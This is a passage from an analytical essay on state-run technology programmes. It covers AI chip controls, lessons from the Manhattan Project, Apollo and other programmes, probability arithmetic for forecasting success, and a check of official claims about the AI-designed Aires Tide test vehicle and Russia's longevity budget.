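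Barnett and Scher nevertheless think a national project would be unacceptably dangerous, because it could start an arms race and whoever controlled it might use it to seize power. They rate the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule as higher than under private development, though these ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They think neither arrangement would reduce the risk of losing control of the AI. Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, so it is not surprising that they find fault with every alternative.

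Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. He argues that it would be more legitimate, less threatening to other countries and less open to misuse than a project run by one state. But it would need many governments and firms to agree, and he accepts that building it could take years or decades.

The research on weapons programmes suggests a further objection. A state-run project would probably be secret, and secrecy makes it harder for scientists to share what they know. The project would also have to attract people who can earn far more in industry and protect them from politicians with a strong interest in the result. The American and Soviet bomb projects show that governments can do this, but the Second World War or its aftermath motivated their scientists, who could not have built a bomb anywhere else.

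Most programmes do not require the state to own the world's best AI. A laboratory that wants an emulator of plutonium can build one itself with its own data and a moderate amount of computing. If it also wants a general assistant, it can download an open-weight model, which the developer lets anyone run.

### Isolation and chip controls

Sanctions have cut Russian research off from the West. "It's impossible to do science in isolation," Ostrovskiy said of them. The sanctions make it harder for Russian scientists to buy equipment and to work with foreign laboratories, where they would learn the unwritten parts of a method. Scientists elsewhere are also less likely to repeat Russian experiments and find the mistakes.

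China built a nuclear bomb by 1964, four years after the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers, which shows that a programme can succeed after being isolated. But China had already learned a great deal from those advisers, so it did not succeed entirely alone. In his reply to reviewers, Hymans argued that foreign help benefits a well-managed project much more than a badly managed one. This implies that losing foreign help should hurt well-managed programmes most.

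The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. The United States and its allies also banned most chip exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Such controls are easier to apply to chips than to most technologies. Many steps in chipmaking depend on one to three companies worldwide, according to Belfield, whereas each controlled type of nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

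The controls have not kept China far behind in AI. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked first among open-weight models on an independent index on 3 December 2026. Enforcement is also imperfect. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, now believes that people are smuggling computers containing its chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). A chip shortage may matter more for running AI than for developing it, because a programme that runs thousands of AI agents day and night needs a great deal of computing long after the model is trained.

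Russia can use Chinese open-weight models without training its own, so a ban on chips does not cut it off from capable AI, though it still needs enough hardware to run them. The delay from a chip shortage depends on how much of a project uses AI. If the shortage doubles computing time, a project that spends 10 per cent of its time on computing takes 10 per cent longer, and one that spends 60 per cent takes 60 per cent longer. China's weapons designers, who rely on simulation, could be nearer the higher figure. Russia's longevity project may hardly use AI, in which case a shortage of laboratory supplies or of scientists like Ostrovskiy would delay it far more than a shortage of chips.

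## Why results are hard to predict

A programme can have good managers, willing scientists and all the chips it needs and still miss its aim, because nobody knows at the start how hard the problem is. Some state programmes have met schedules that many informed people thought impossible, while others have failed with technologies that looked ready.

### Six programmes compared

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo put people on the Moon. In 1971 President Richard Nixon signed a law that began the "war on cancer". In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative tried to build intelligent machines. Operation Warp Speed funded vaccines against COVID-19. Only the two computing programmes were about AI, and Strategic Computing also funded chips and faster computers. The other four owed little or nothing to AI.

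| Programme | Aim | Knowledge at the start | Cost in 2023 dollars | Time | Result | Side benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb before Germany had one | Nuclear fission, but no chain reaction yet | $37 billion | 1942–46 | Bomb tested in July 1945 | Nuclear reactors, national laboratories |
| Apollo | Astronauts on the Moon and safely back | The physics, and rockets that could reach orbit | $177 billion | 1961–72 | Landing in July 1969 | Lunar science, better electronics |
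| War on cancer | A cure, which some backers promised by 1976 | Little about how cancer begins | About $11 billion in the first three years | From 1971 | No general cure; death rate falling since 1991 | Molecular biology, biotechnology |
| Fifth Generation | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Small programs that could reason | About $1 billion | 1982–92 | Working machines that industry did not want | Trained engineers |
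| Strategic Computing | Machines that see, hear, speak and think | Small AI programs, and faster chips on the way | About $2.5 billion | 1983–93 | No machine intelligence | Parallel computers, planning software |
| Operation Warp Speed | 300 million vaccine doses, the first by January 2021 | Years of research on coronaviruses and vaccine methods | $21 billion | 2020–21 | Two vaccines by December 2020, but doses late | A new type of vaccine |

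The costs of the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Warp Speed come from *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues. The other three costs are rough conversions of older figures. Even the cost of a famous programme is uncertain. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to the first landing alone, about 50% more than D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues' figure after adjusting for inflation. Insiders think Warp Speed spent $26 billion to $30 billion, not the official $18 billion.

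Warp Speed is hard to classify as a success or a failure. Its first two vaccines were about 95 per cent effective in trials, and regulators authorised both within seven months of the launch. But by the end of January 2021 companies had released only 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the goal, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The companies lacked factory space, materials and trained staff. As with new warheads, production became the bottleneck once the design was ready.

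### Whether the science was settled

The usual explanation for such different results is that programmes succeed when the science is settled and only engineering remains. Arthur Upton, who directed the US National Cancer Institute from 1977 to 1979, often had to explain why the war on cancer was going more slowly than the Manhattan Project and Apollo. In *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (Nixon, Rauscher and colleagues, 1991), he recalled answering that those two were "essentially engineering efforts" that scientists knew enough to plan and schedule in detail, and that nobody knew enough about cancer to do the same. Craig Thompson, then head of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, later made the same comparison with Apollo in the centre's *Mission Possible?*.

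Apollo and the war on cancer both fit this explanation well. In December 1969 campaigners bought newspaper advertisements that told Nixon he could cure cancer. The advertisements quoted Sidney Farber, a leading cancer doctor, as saying that only will, money and planning were lacking. Sol Spiegelman, who ran Columbia University's cancer institute, replied that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

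However, a politician could have found equally qualified people who disagreed with Spiegelman. Besides Farber, there was Kenneth Endicott, the first director of a government programme to test cancer drugs, who had predicted that a complete cure was "almost sure to follow", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*. Spiegelman was right, but this was much harder to know in 1971 than it is now.

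During the Second World War, an American commission developed a flu vaccine in less than two years, building on research from the 1930s, while crash programmes for vaccines against anthrax and other little-understood germs failed. D'Souza and colleagues conclude that crash programmes suit technologies in the middle of the readiness scale, where the main principles are known but the product does not yet exist. Two of the researchers work for IFP, which supports Genesis.

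The Manhattan Project is a weaker example than Upton suggested of a project with only engineering left to do. Scientists had discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938. When President Franklin Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942, nobody had yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Managers did not know which fuel they could produce in time, so they built plants for both uranium and plutonium. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that their plutonium would not work in the simplest type of bomb, and they had to develop a much more difficult one. An early estimate put the cost at about $148 million, but the final figure was $2.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

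Warp Speed is another mixed case. Its most successful vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for cells to make a viral protein. Scientists had studied the method for years, but regulators had never approved an mRNA vaccine, and DNA vaccines had been disappointing. D'Souza and colleagues say that mRNA vaccines were at about level 6 or 7 of 9 on the readiness scale just before the pandemic. They cite a GAO assessment published in 2021, after the vaccines had worked, so hindsight may have raised the rating.

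Results are hard to predict even when the science is settled. Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project built five models of a new parallel computer, one of them with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. The project's approach had "seemed a wise choice in 1982", according to a 1992 New York Times article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, but computer companies moved in another direction.

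After the oil crisis of 1973, American energy research received about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars from 1975 to 1980, as much as Apollo received on average. But the government wanted energy to be cheap, clean and secure, and private companies had to be willing to buy the results. A state corporation for making synthetic fuels closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again. The government was the customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, so their usefulness did not depend on a market price.

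DARPA's Strategic Computing programme is the strongest warning about hindsight. Its planners thought they were starting at the right moment, because computer chips, new computer designs and AI software all "seemed ripe in the early 1980s" (Roland and Shiman 2002, *Strategic Computing*). The science of machine intelligence now looks as if it was unsettled then, mainly because the programme failed to produce a thinking machine.

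For a state-directed programme to succeed, scientists need to know enough to name several routes to the goal, even if the science is not settled. They also need a test that will soon show whether a route has worked. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed met both conditions. The war on cancer met neither, since cancer is many diseases and a treatment for one may do nothing for another. Slowing human ageing has many possible routes but no quick test. Adapting an existing warhead is much closer to engineering, though the designers cannot test it by detonating it.

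A government could avoid hindsight bias by asking outside scientists to rate the readiness of each necessary technology before the programme starts, and publishing the ratings. Comparing the ratings with the results would show how well experts can recognise settled science in advance.

### The arithmetic of successive steps

Most programmes need several things to go right. Suppose a programme has six necessary steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success if the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that all six succeed is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 53 per cent.

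| Chance of each step | All of 6 steps | All of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 3% |
| 80% | 26% | 11% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% |

Few experts could say whether a new piece of engineering has an 80 or a 90 per cent chance of working. But if a programme needs six such pieces to work, and each succeeds or fails independently, its overall chance of success is about 26 per cent at the lower figure and 53 per cent at the higher one. Two people can therefore nearly agree about every step and still disagree about whether the programme will probably succeed.

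One weak step can matter more than all the others. If five steps each have a 95 per cent chance of success and the sixth has 20 per cent, the programme has a 15 per cent chance. Making the five good steps certain would raise this only to 20 per cent, while raising the weak one to 60 per cent would triple it to 46 per cent. Strategic Computing had this problem with its planned self-driving military vehicle. The vehicle needed computer vision, which did not improve enough, and faster chips could not make up for that.

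Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can make almost any project look hopeless. A sceptic can divide a project into 20 steps, give each a seemingly generous 90 per cent chance of success, and conclude that the whole project has a 12 per cent chance. But some of those steps may not be necessary, because engineers often find a way round a failure. And if the first ten steps succeed, the team is probably good, so the next ten are more likely to succeed.

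The chance that a programme succeeds can change a great deal if its steps are not independent. Suppose a programme has six steps, all of which must succeed, and is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Each step has a 95 per cent chance of success if the programme is well run and 65 per cent if it is badly run, so the average is 80 per cent. If the steps were independent, the chance that all six succeed would be about 26 per cent. In this example, it is about 41 per cent, because every step depends on how well the programme is run and successes therefore tend to come together. Once the first three steps have succeeded, the chance of finishing rises to 72 per cent, compared with 51 per cent if the steps were independent.

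A shared cause of success or failure improves a programme's chances when every step has to succeed, but reduces them when only one of several parallel routes has to work. D'Souza and colleagues illustrate this with 20 vaccines that were in development when Operation Warp Speed was choosing which to support. The four most promising each had a 28.8 per cent chance of success. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 74.3 per cent. But three of the four used the same method, an inactivated virus, and would all fail if that method did not work against COVID-19. Allowing for this lowers the figure to 63.1 per cent.

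The best group of four included an mRNA vaccine with worse odds, at 21.6 per cent. Replacing one of the three similar vaccines with it raised the group's chance to 65.8 per cent. Each additional vaccine added less. All 20 together had an 87.3 per cent chance, and the last one added 0.2 percentage points.

The chance of success also depends on whether parallel teams share results at each step. Suppose a government funds two teams to work through the same six steps, and each attempt at a step has an independent 80 per cent chance of success. If the teams never exchange results, the chance that at least one finishes is about 46 per cent. If both can continue from whichever attempt succeeded at each step, the chance is about 78 per cent. A secret programme that keeps its teams apart therefore loses much of the benefit of having two.

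Trying several routes at once costs more than trying them one at a time, so it makes most sense when delay is very expensive. By one estimate, the pandemic cost the United States $26 billion a day, more than Operation Warp Speed's entire official budget. When there is less hurry, a team can try the most promising route first and use what it learns to choose the next. In ageing research, each trial takes years, so testing treatments one by one could take decades, but starting all the trials now would mean choosing the treatments with little knowledge.

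### Learning from similar projects

Because estimates for individual steps are so uncertain, some forecasters start with the record of similar projects, a method called reference-class forecasting. They choose a group of comparable past projects, find out how those went, and use the group's record as a first estimate for the new project. They then adjust that estimate for what is different about the new project.

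The researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected results from more than 16,000 projects. His co-author Dan Gardner told Mind Tools (2023) that just under half came in on budget, and only 8.5 per cent were both on budget and on time. Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget* reports that 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. Saïd Business School's *How large are megaprojects* covers a different sample of 3,022 projects, of which 27 per cent were on budget and 0.2 per cent met all three tests. Complete success was rare in both samples, but the share of projects that kept to their budgets differed considerably.

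Some projects exceed their budgets by far more than the average. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* gives an average cost overrun of 62 per cent. Among computing projects, 18 per cent run more than 50 per cent over budget, and their average overrun is 447 per cent. These projects alone add about 80 percentage points to the average overrun for computing projects. A programme that budgets for a typical overrun may therefore still be ruined by a much larger one.

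NNSA's new uranium building in Tennessee is about 58 per cent over its original budget, close to the average overrun of 62 per cent. If the main building of the South Carolina pit plant overran by 62 per cent, its cost would rise from $23.5 billion to about $38 billion. A forecaster should lower this starting estimate if much of the design and contracting is complete, but NNSA set the plant's budget with less of the design finished than usual.

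Managers often resist comparing their projects with others. PMI's *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* describes "uniqueness bias", in which unusual technology leads managers to treat their project as one of a kind. A warhead factory may contain unique machines, but its builders still need concrete, welders and approved drawings, which can be late in the same ways as on any other site.

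The method is much worse at predicting whether a programme will achieve an extreme aim. Most of the data cover cost and schedule, and a programme can overrun both and still achieve its aim. The Manhattan Project cost about 15 times its early estimate, yet hardly anyone calls it a failure.

There are also too few similar cases to predict from. Three of the six programmes in the table, the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Warp Speed, achieved all or most of their main aim. Even if the six were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent.

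Well-known state programmes are not a random sample, because people remember successes more than failures. LSE's *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* (2023) points out that the bomb grew out of a much larger wartime research effort, which few people now mention. Suppose 20 of 100 state programmes succeeded. If historians remembered half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, they would know of ten successes and eight failures. The success rate would appear to be 56 per cent instead of 20.

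D'Souza and colleagues selected projects partly by fame. They asked an AI chatbot for a list of important American projects, removed the unsuitable ones and kept those that cost more than $1 billion. They admit that such a list will have errors. A chatbot is also likely to list the projects that people have written about most. Programmes that stayed secret are missing, and a government has more reason to keep a failure secret than a success. Hymans's list of 17 nuclear weapons projects is better because historians have uncovered many of the failures, but it covers only one kind of weapon.

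Basing a prediction on the wrong group of past projects can be worse than using no group at all. Fewer than 7 per cent of vaccines sponsored outside industry get from development to approval, and the process usually takes ten years or more. If each of Warp Speed's six vaccines had had an independent 7 per cent chance, the odds of four or more winning approval would have been about 1 in 3,100, yet four were approved. The 7 per cent figure was a poor guide because large companies developed these vaccines with almost unlimited public money, and a worldwide outbreak let trials finish quickly.

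A forecaster can reduce these problems by comparing each stage with a different group of past cases, such as drug trials for testing a new drug and large construction projects for building a weapons factory. Where a stage has no such group, as with discovering how to slow human ageing, the forecaster should give a wide range of estimates.

### When the tool changes faster than the plan

AI makes results harder to forecast because it can change so much after a programme starts. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, have been growing about tenfold a year, so a programme that takes three years to hire staff and build laboratories will use very different AI from what it planned for. An estimate made at the start can be too high or too low, as past forecasts have been.

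Forecasts about AI can be decades too early even when the goal is achievable. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match 40 years after his prediction. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was meant to produce a self-driving vehicle by the early 1990s. DARPA cancelled the vehicle, but related research vehicles led to later competitions and eventually to commercial driverless cars, according to *ARPA and SCI*, a review on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

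Other forecasts have been too cautious. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13 per cent by June 2022 and 50 per cent only in 2025, but a Google model reached 50 per cent in June 2022.

Early promise was a poor guide to which parts of Strategic Computing's AI research would succeed. Roland and Shiman found that the two most promising parts, computer vision and expert systems (programs that follow rules written down from human experts), became the greatest disappointments. The work on speech and language, however, met or exceeded the ambitious goals of the 1983 plan. By autumn 1989, one system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy.

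The planners correctly predicted that computers would become much faster, but they overestimated what the extra speed would achieve. They wanted expert systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 rules a second, when existing ones had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Even with faster computers, people still had to write the rules. MYCIN, an earlier medical system, had taken 20 person-years for 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years, and larger sets of rules also became harder to control.

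Today's AI, by contrast, learns from data, and developers have repeatedly made it more capable by giving it more data and computing power. Forecasts based on computing power are therefore more reasonable now than in 1983. They are still unreliable for problems with little data, such as finding drugs that slow ageing, where the shortage of examples could hold back progress as the shortage of rules did.

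Even a very large error in forecasting how much AI speeds up a task may matter less than it seems. For example, planners might expect AI to double the speed of 40 per cent of a project. If it makes that part 100 times as fast instead, the project will finish only about a quarter sooner than they forecast. Underestimating the share of the work that AI can do would be a much bigger mistake. Planners therefore most need to forecast which tasks AI will be able to take over, and progress on the tasks it already does is only a partial guide to that.

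Fast progress in AI can also make it sensible to wait. Suppose a calculation would take four years with today's AI, and the tools double in speed every year. A team that waits a year before starting will finish three years from now instead of four. Waiting does not help with a ten-year study of how people age, since better computers will not shorten the ten years. A programme with both kinds of work should start the slow physical studies first and put off choosing its AI models for as long as it can.

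Unpredictable results are hard to reconcile with the way governments approve large budgets. Robert Kahn, who first proposed Strategic Computing, thought research was too unpredictable for a detailed plan. But Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, needed to tell Congress what it would get for its money, so the published plan included specific military products and dates. Roland and Shiman think Kahn was the more realistic of the two. Japan's government, by contrast, kept to its Fifth Generation plan for a decade. Such patience is usually an advantage, but in this case it left the government with technology that companies no longer wanted.

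Stephen Squires, who later led much of the American programme, partly addressed this problem by giving new ideas small budgets and increasing them only when the technology proved capable of more. A government that funded AI tools this way would depend less on its forecast at the launch, but would find it harder to promise a particular result by a particular year.

### Missing the aim and producing something else

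Strategic Computing did not build a thinking machine, but one of its later projects, DART, helped the armed forces plan how to move troops and equipment. In 1990 they used it to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Supporters say the savings repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. A former DARPA director said DART repaid 30 years of the agency's investment in AI within months. He had a strong interest in defending the agency's spending, but even a fraction of that saving would be a good return.

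The programme's work on parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors, may have mattered more. The programme also supported MOSIS, a service that made chips from designs by students and researchers for a few hundred dollars, usually within two months. MOSIS handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its peak year. It gave thousands of people a cheap way to test their own ideas, which was useful whether or not anyone built an intelligent machine.

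The war on cancer had even broader effects. In the 1980s the National Cancer Institute received about a quarter of the budget of the National Institutes of Health but paid for half of American research in molecular biology, according to Vincent DeVita, who directed the institute for most of that decade. Other former officials gave the programme some of the credit for the biotechnology industry and for progress against AIDS. They were judging their own work, so their praise should be treated with some caution. However, scientists supported by the programme did make basic discoveries about the genes that cause cancer, and those discoveries have since led to treatments.

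The US cancer death rate rose until 1991 and had fallen by 34 per cent by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society (2026). The decline has prevented 4.8 million deaths, and *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes it largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Research contributed to all three, but much of the gain from less smoking came from taxes, laws and public warnings. The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021) records that the most optimistic backers had promised a cure by 1976, 15 years before the death rate began to fall.

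Side benefits make it easy to defend almost any programme afterwards. A billion dollars spent on research will nearly always train some scientists and produce some useful tools. Judging the programme requires comparing its results with what the same money would have produced elsewhere, which nobody can observe directly. The Fifth Generation project trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, but an ordinary university programme could have done that without designing a new kind of computer.

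People can also change a project's aim afterwards. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) argues that critics were wrong to judge the Fifth Generation project by its commercial results, because its main purpose was basic research to benefit the whole world. The official goal was research on a new kind of computing, but the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said in 1992 that critics were attacking it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals". There would be less to argue about if the government had written down at the start what would count as success.

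## Checking a published claim

When nobody has written down in advance what counts as success, officials can decide afterwards, and they tend to choose a flattering definition. Outsiders can often correct the resulting claim with dates, budgets and interviews that the same institutions have published. Russia's longevity project and Aires Tide, the American test vehicle that AI helped to design, show how much these checks can reveal.

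### Why officials overstate

An agency that wants money from Congress has a reason to present its work well. In April 2026 Williams asked for $32.8 billion for NNSA, including $910 million for the simulation and computing programme that will use Genesis. He also said the agency intended to demonstrate new weapon systems within two years and deliver usable ones within two years after that. In June, while Congress was still considering the request, NNSA announced that it had developed Aires Tide in a fraction of the usual time, which made those dates look more realistic.

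The agency also wanted a large audience. It displayed the 11-foot vehicle at a fair on the National Mall in Washington, and Williams compared the achievement to the Manhattan Project, according to Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026).

Fast weapons design can deter rivals, as Williams hopes, only if they believe it is fast, so an official could also exaggerate the speed in the belief that this makes the country safer. But Russian and Chinese intelligence analysts probably check such figures more carefully than newspaper readers do, so an exaggeration is more likely to mislead American voters than the rivals it is meant to deter.

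In Russia, Putin is the audience that matters most, and officials who want to keep his favour can hardly say publicly that the longevity project's targets are out of reach.

Published claims can also be too high without anyone exaggerating, if an agency announces only the best result from many projects. Genesis had 297 projects to choose from by October. Suppose 20 teams try AI and each really doubles its speed, but their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be a little over fourfold, about twice the true gain.

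Details also get lost when other publications repeat a story. Sandia National Laboratories wrote in *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* that researchers had designed, built and tested several vehicles in the five months to March 2026, and that a drop test took place on 19 May. Aerospace Testing International then reported that engineers had designed, built and "flight-tested" the vehicle in five months, although it gave the May dates later in the same article.

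All these motives would be present even if every figure were exact, so the figures need checking separately.

### Six checks

The following checks need no secret information.

1. **Restate the claim so that it could be false.** Nothing could disprove the statement that AI is transforming weapons design. It is possible to disprove the statement that a team using AI built a certain vehicle in five months, when a similar one used to take two years.
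2. **Fix the readiness level.** Work out what exists today, as opposed to what it might lead to.
3. **Find the baseline.** "Seven times faster" means nothing until someone says which earlier project took seven times as long.
4. **Separate AI's share from other causes.** New machines, extra money and a hand-picked team can also make a project faster.
5. **Check the dates.** A programme cannot have caused something that happened before it began.
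6. **Look for publications, data and outside replication.** These let people who have no stake in the result find mistakes in it.

NASA devised the readiness scale in the 1970s, and many governments now use a version of it. Health agencies have adapted it for medicines, and the equivalents shown here are approximate.

| Level | For a machine | For a drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists know the basic principle | Scientists know of a possible target in the body |
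| 2 | Someone has proposed a use for it | Someone has proposed a way to act on the target |
| 3 | Experiments show that the key idea works | A compound works in cells |
| 4 | The parts work together in a laboratory | A compound works in animals |
| 5 | The parts work in fairly realistic conditions | Animal safety tests are under way |
| 6 | A prototype works in fairly realistic conditions | Phase 1 trial |
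| 7 | A full prototype works in real conditions | Phase 2 trial |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests | Phase 3 trial and approval |
| 9 | The system has proved itself in use | Doctors use it routinely |

The steps between levels differ in size. Moving a drug from level 3 to level 4 may take a few months of tests in mice, while moving from 7 to 8 can take years of trials with hundreds of patients. A rating also applies only to a particular use, so the same engine could be at level 9 in a lorry and level 4 in an aircraft.

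The last check matters because an announcement alone is weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a team has succeeded. If officials would announce success 90 per cent of the time when the team had succeeded and 60 per cent of the time when it had not, the announcement should raise that estimate only to 60 per cent. If the team also publishes detailed data, and 60 per cent of successful teams would do so but only 5 per cent of unsuccessful ones could, the estimate should rise to about 95 per cent.

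### Seven times faster than what

The headline figures for Aires Tide come from the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Aires Tide, a National Security Innovation* (2026). The agency claimed that the vehicle was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". That could refer to the whole project or only to making the vehicle. The first reading is the stronger claim, and a testable version of it is that the laboratories went from a first design to a tested vehicle in a seventh of the time and for a fifteenth of the money their usual methods would have taken.

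Sandia's own dates do not support the claimed sevenfold speed-up. The laboratory said the work took five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and would usually take about two years, which is a speed-up of 4.8 times. Since Sandia gave only the months, the work could have taken four to six months, which puts the speed-up between four and six times.

| What to compare | Usual time | Time for Aires Tide | Speed-up |
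|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia's figures for design, building and testing | About 24 months | 5 months | 4.8 |
| The same, but ending with the drop on 19 May | About 24 months | About 7.5 months | 3.2 |
| What a sevenfold gain for the project would require | 35 months | 5 months | 7 |
| What a sevenfold gain in printing would require | About 6 weeks | Under 6 days | 7 |

The second row may be too harsh, because Sandia did not say whether its usual two years include a flight.

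NNSA may have used an older or slower project as its baseline. Los Alamos National Laboratory has a series of rapid rocket tests that can fly about every six months, whereas traditional launches are possible only every few years. If "a few years" means three, Aires Tide was 7.2 times faster than the traditional schedule, but the time between launches is not the time it takes to develop a vehicle. Compared with the six-month series, Aires Tide was hardly faster at all.

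The agency may also have meant exactly what it wrote and compared only the manufacturing. Deborah Frincke, a senior manager at Sandia, spoke of "producing these vehicles in weeks, at 15 times lower costs than traditional methods". Sandia printed the whole structure in less than six days. If conventional workshops would have needed about six weeks, that step was seven times faster. Both headline figures would then be accurate, but they would be little evidence of how much AI speeds up design.

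The cost figure has the same ambiguity. Suppose, for illustration, that designing a vehicle costs $6 million with either method, and that each copy costs $3 million to machine or $200,000 to print. A printed copy is then 15 times cheaper, but a project that makes one vehicle costs $6.2 million instead of $9 million, a saving of less than a third. It is also unclear from the published ratio whether NNSA counted its supercomputer time or the new manufacturing centre, opened in February 2026, where Sandia's partners printed the metal version.

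### What flew

Aires Tide is a vehicle meant to carry sensors that measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would meet on its way to a target. It is not itself a weapon, and Sandia describes it as a concept demonstrator, "not for production".

NNSA announced that its scientists had carried out two successful flight tests by dropping "the vehicle" from 32,000 feet. The engineers said in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that they had released two smaller versions from a hydrogen balloon over a test range in Utah and recovered one. Sandia says the one it dropped on 19 May was half scale, which means it had only about an eighth of the volume of the full-size vehicle that went on show in Washington.

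The drops were also too slow to test whether the vehicle would survive the heat of re-entry, although its ability to withstand heat was one of the things the engineers had used AI to improve. Even with no air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres a second, while the warhead of a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7,000. The tests could check whether the vehicle fell stably, whether its flight controls and radio link worked, and how much it shook.

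On this evidence, Aires Tide is at about level 5 or 6 for slow flight through the lower atmosphere, and perhaps level 4 for re-entry. The method has reached a higher level for making test vehicles than for weapons. NNSA has not announced a warhead designed this way, and such a warhead would still need certification and production, which take up most of a warhead programme.

### AI, printing and the Genesis label

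AI contributed to the project's design work. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said that engineers connected an AI model to their simulation software. An engineer could ask for a structure that held the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat, and the model would run simulations, compare the results and offer several options. It also helped to decide where to put sensors and power connections. Without such a system, engineers set up each simulation by hand and test far fewer designs. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory contributed further simulations and used AI to optimise the payload.

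3D printing also saved time. The team divided the cone into seven pieces that fitted inside one another, so the printer could make them all at once. Turner said that standard manufacturing "would take us forever", and that commercial partners could not print the fuselage at the size and speed the team needed.

The published figures do not show how much of the gain came from AI and how much from printing. Suppose an older project took 12 months to design, 10 to manufacture and 2 to test. AI cuts the design to 2.5 months and printing cuts the manufacturing to half a month, so the total falls from 24 months to 5, a speed-up of 4.8. Either change alone would have cut the total only to 14.5 months, a speed-up of 1.7, because the other stage would still have been slow. In this example, neither AI nor printing can be credited with the whole gain.

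It is harder to estimate how many months other causes account for. The team used two of the country's most powerful supercomputers, and Patrick Hylton, Sandia's chief of staff for Genesis, called the vehicle "the flagship demonstrator" for the programme. Flagship projects tend to get good staff and quick decisions, which a routine project would lack. On the other hand, Turner said that one of the main difficulties was getting the laboratories to share design files. If they have solved that problem, the next vehicle could take less time.

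The dates suggest that Genesis did not produce Aires Tide. Trump signed the order on 24 November 2025, but the work had begun in October. The engineers used a model that SIGNAL Media calls "OpenAI Version 3", presumably o3, which was already running on the Venado supercomputer by August 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Officials may have been planning Genesis before Trump signed the order, and the programme may have helped the project later with money or access. But NNSA credits the platform with a project that started without it when it calls the vehicle the platform's "first tangible demonstration", though this does not reduce what AI contributed.

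### The engineers' reply

Turner has an answer to doubts about the baseline. "We have data on doing things like this," he told SIGNAL Media, and he said that comparisons of cost and time showed the new method was substantially faster and cheaper. This is credible because Sandia has built test vehicles for decades, and its engineers know better than any outsider how long one normally takes. They also have some reason to be careful, since colleagues at the other laboratories would notice a large exaggeration.

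But NNSA announced the ratios without the figures behind them, so outsiders can't tell which older vehicle the engineers used for comparison. A fair comparison would be with another demonstrator. If the usual two years produce a vehicle that has passed all its qualification tests, a finished vehicle would still need some of the time saved on Aires Tide. The agency could settle most of this by publishing the start date, finish date, staff hours and cost of one earlier vehicle of similar size and purpose. It could probably do so without revealing anything about warheads.

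The laboratories' achievement is still impressive. In about five months, four sites designed and built several versions of a new test vehicle, using AI to run many of the simulations, and they flew two small versions two months later. The laboratories say this was roughly five times as fast as usual. The public evidence supports that account, but not a sevenfold gain from AI.

### Two trillion roubles

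Russia's longevity project, officially called New Health Preservation Technologies, has promised more than it has shown, so we check its budget first. *Russia Develops 'Anti-Aging Vaccine' Targeting Cellular Aging*, in The Moscow Times, reports a budget of more than 2 trillion roubles, or $26.4 billion. The government's guide to the federal budget, *Бюджет для граждан* (2024), gives a very different figure.

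| Planned federal spending, billion roubles | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Health Preservation Technologies | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
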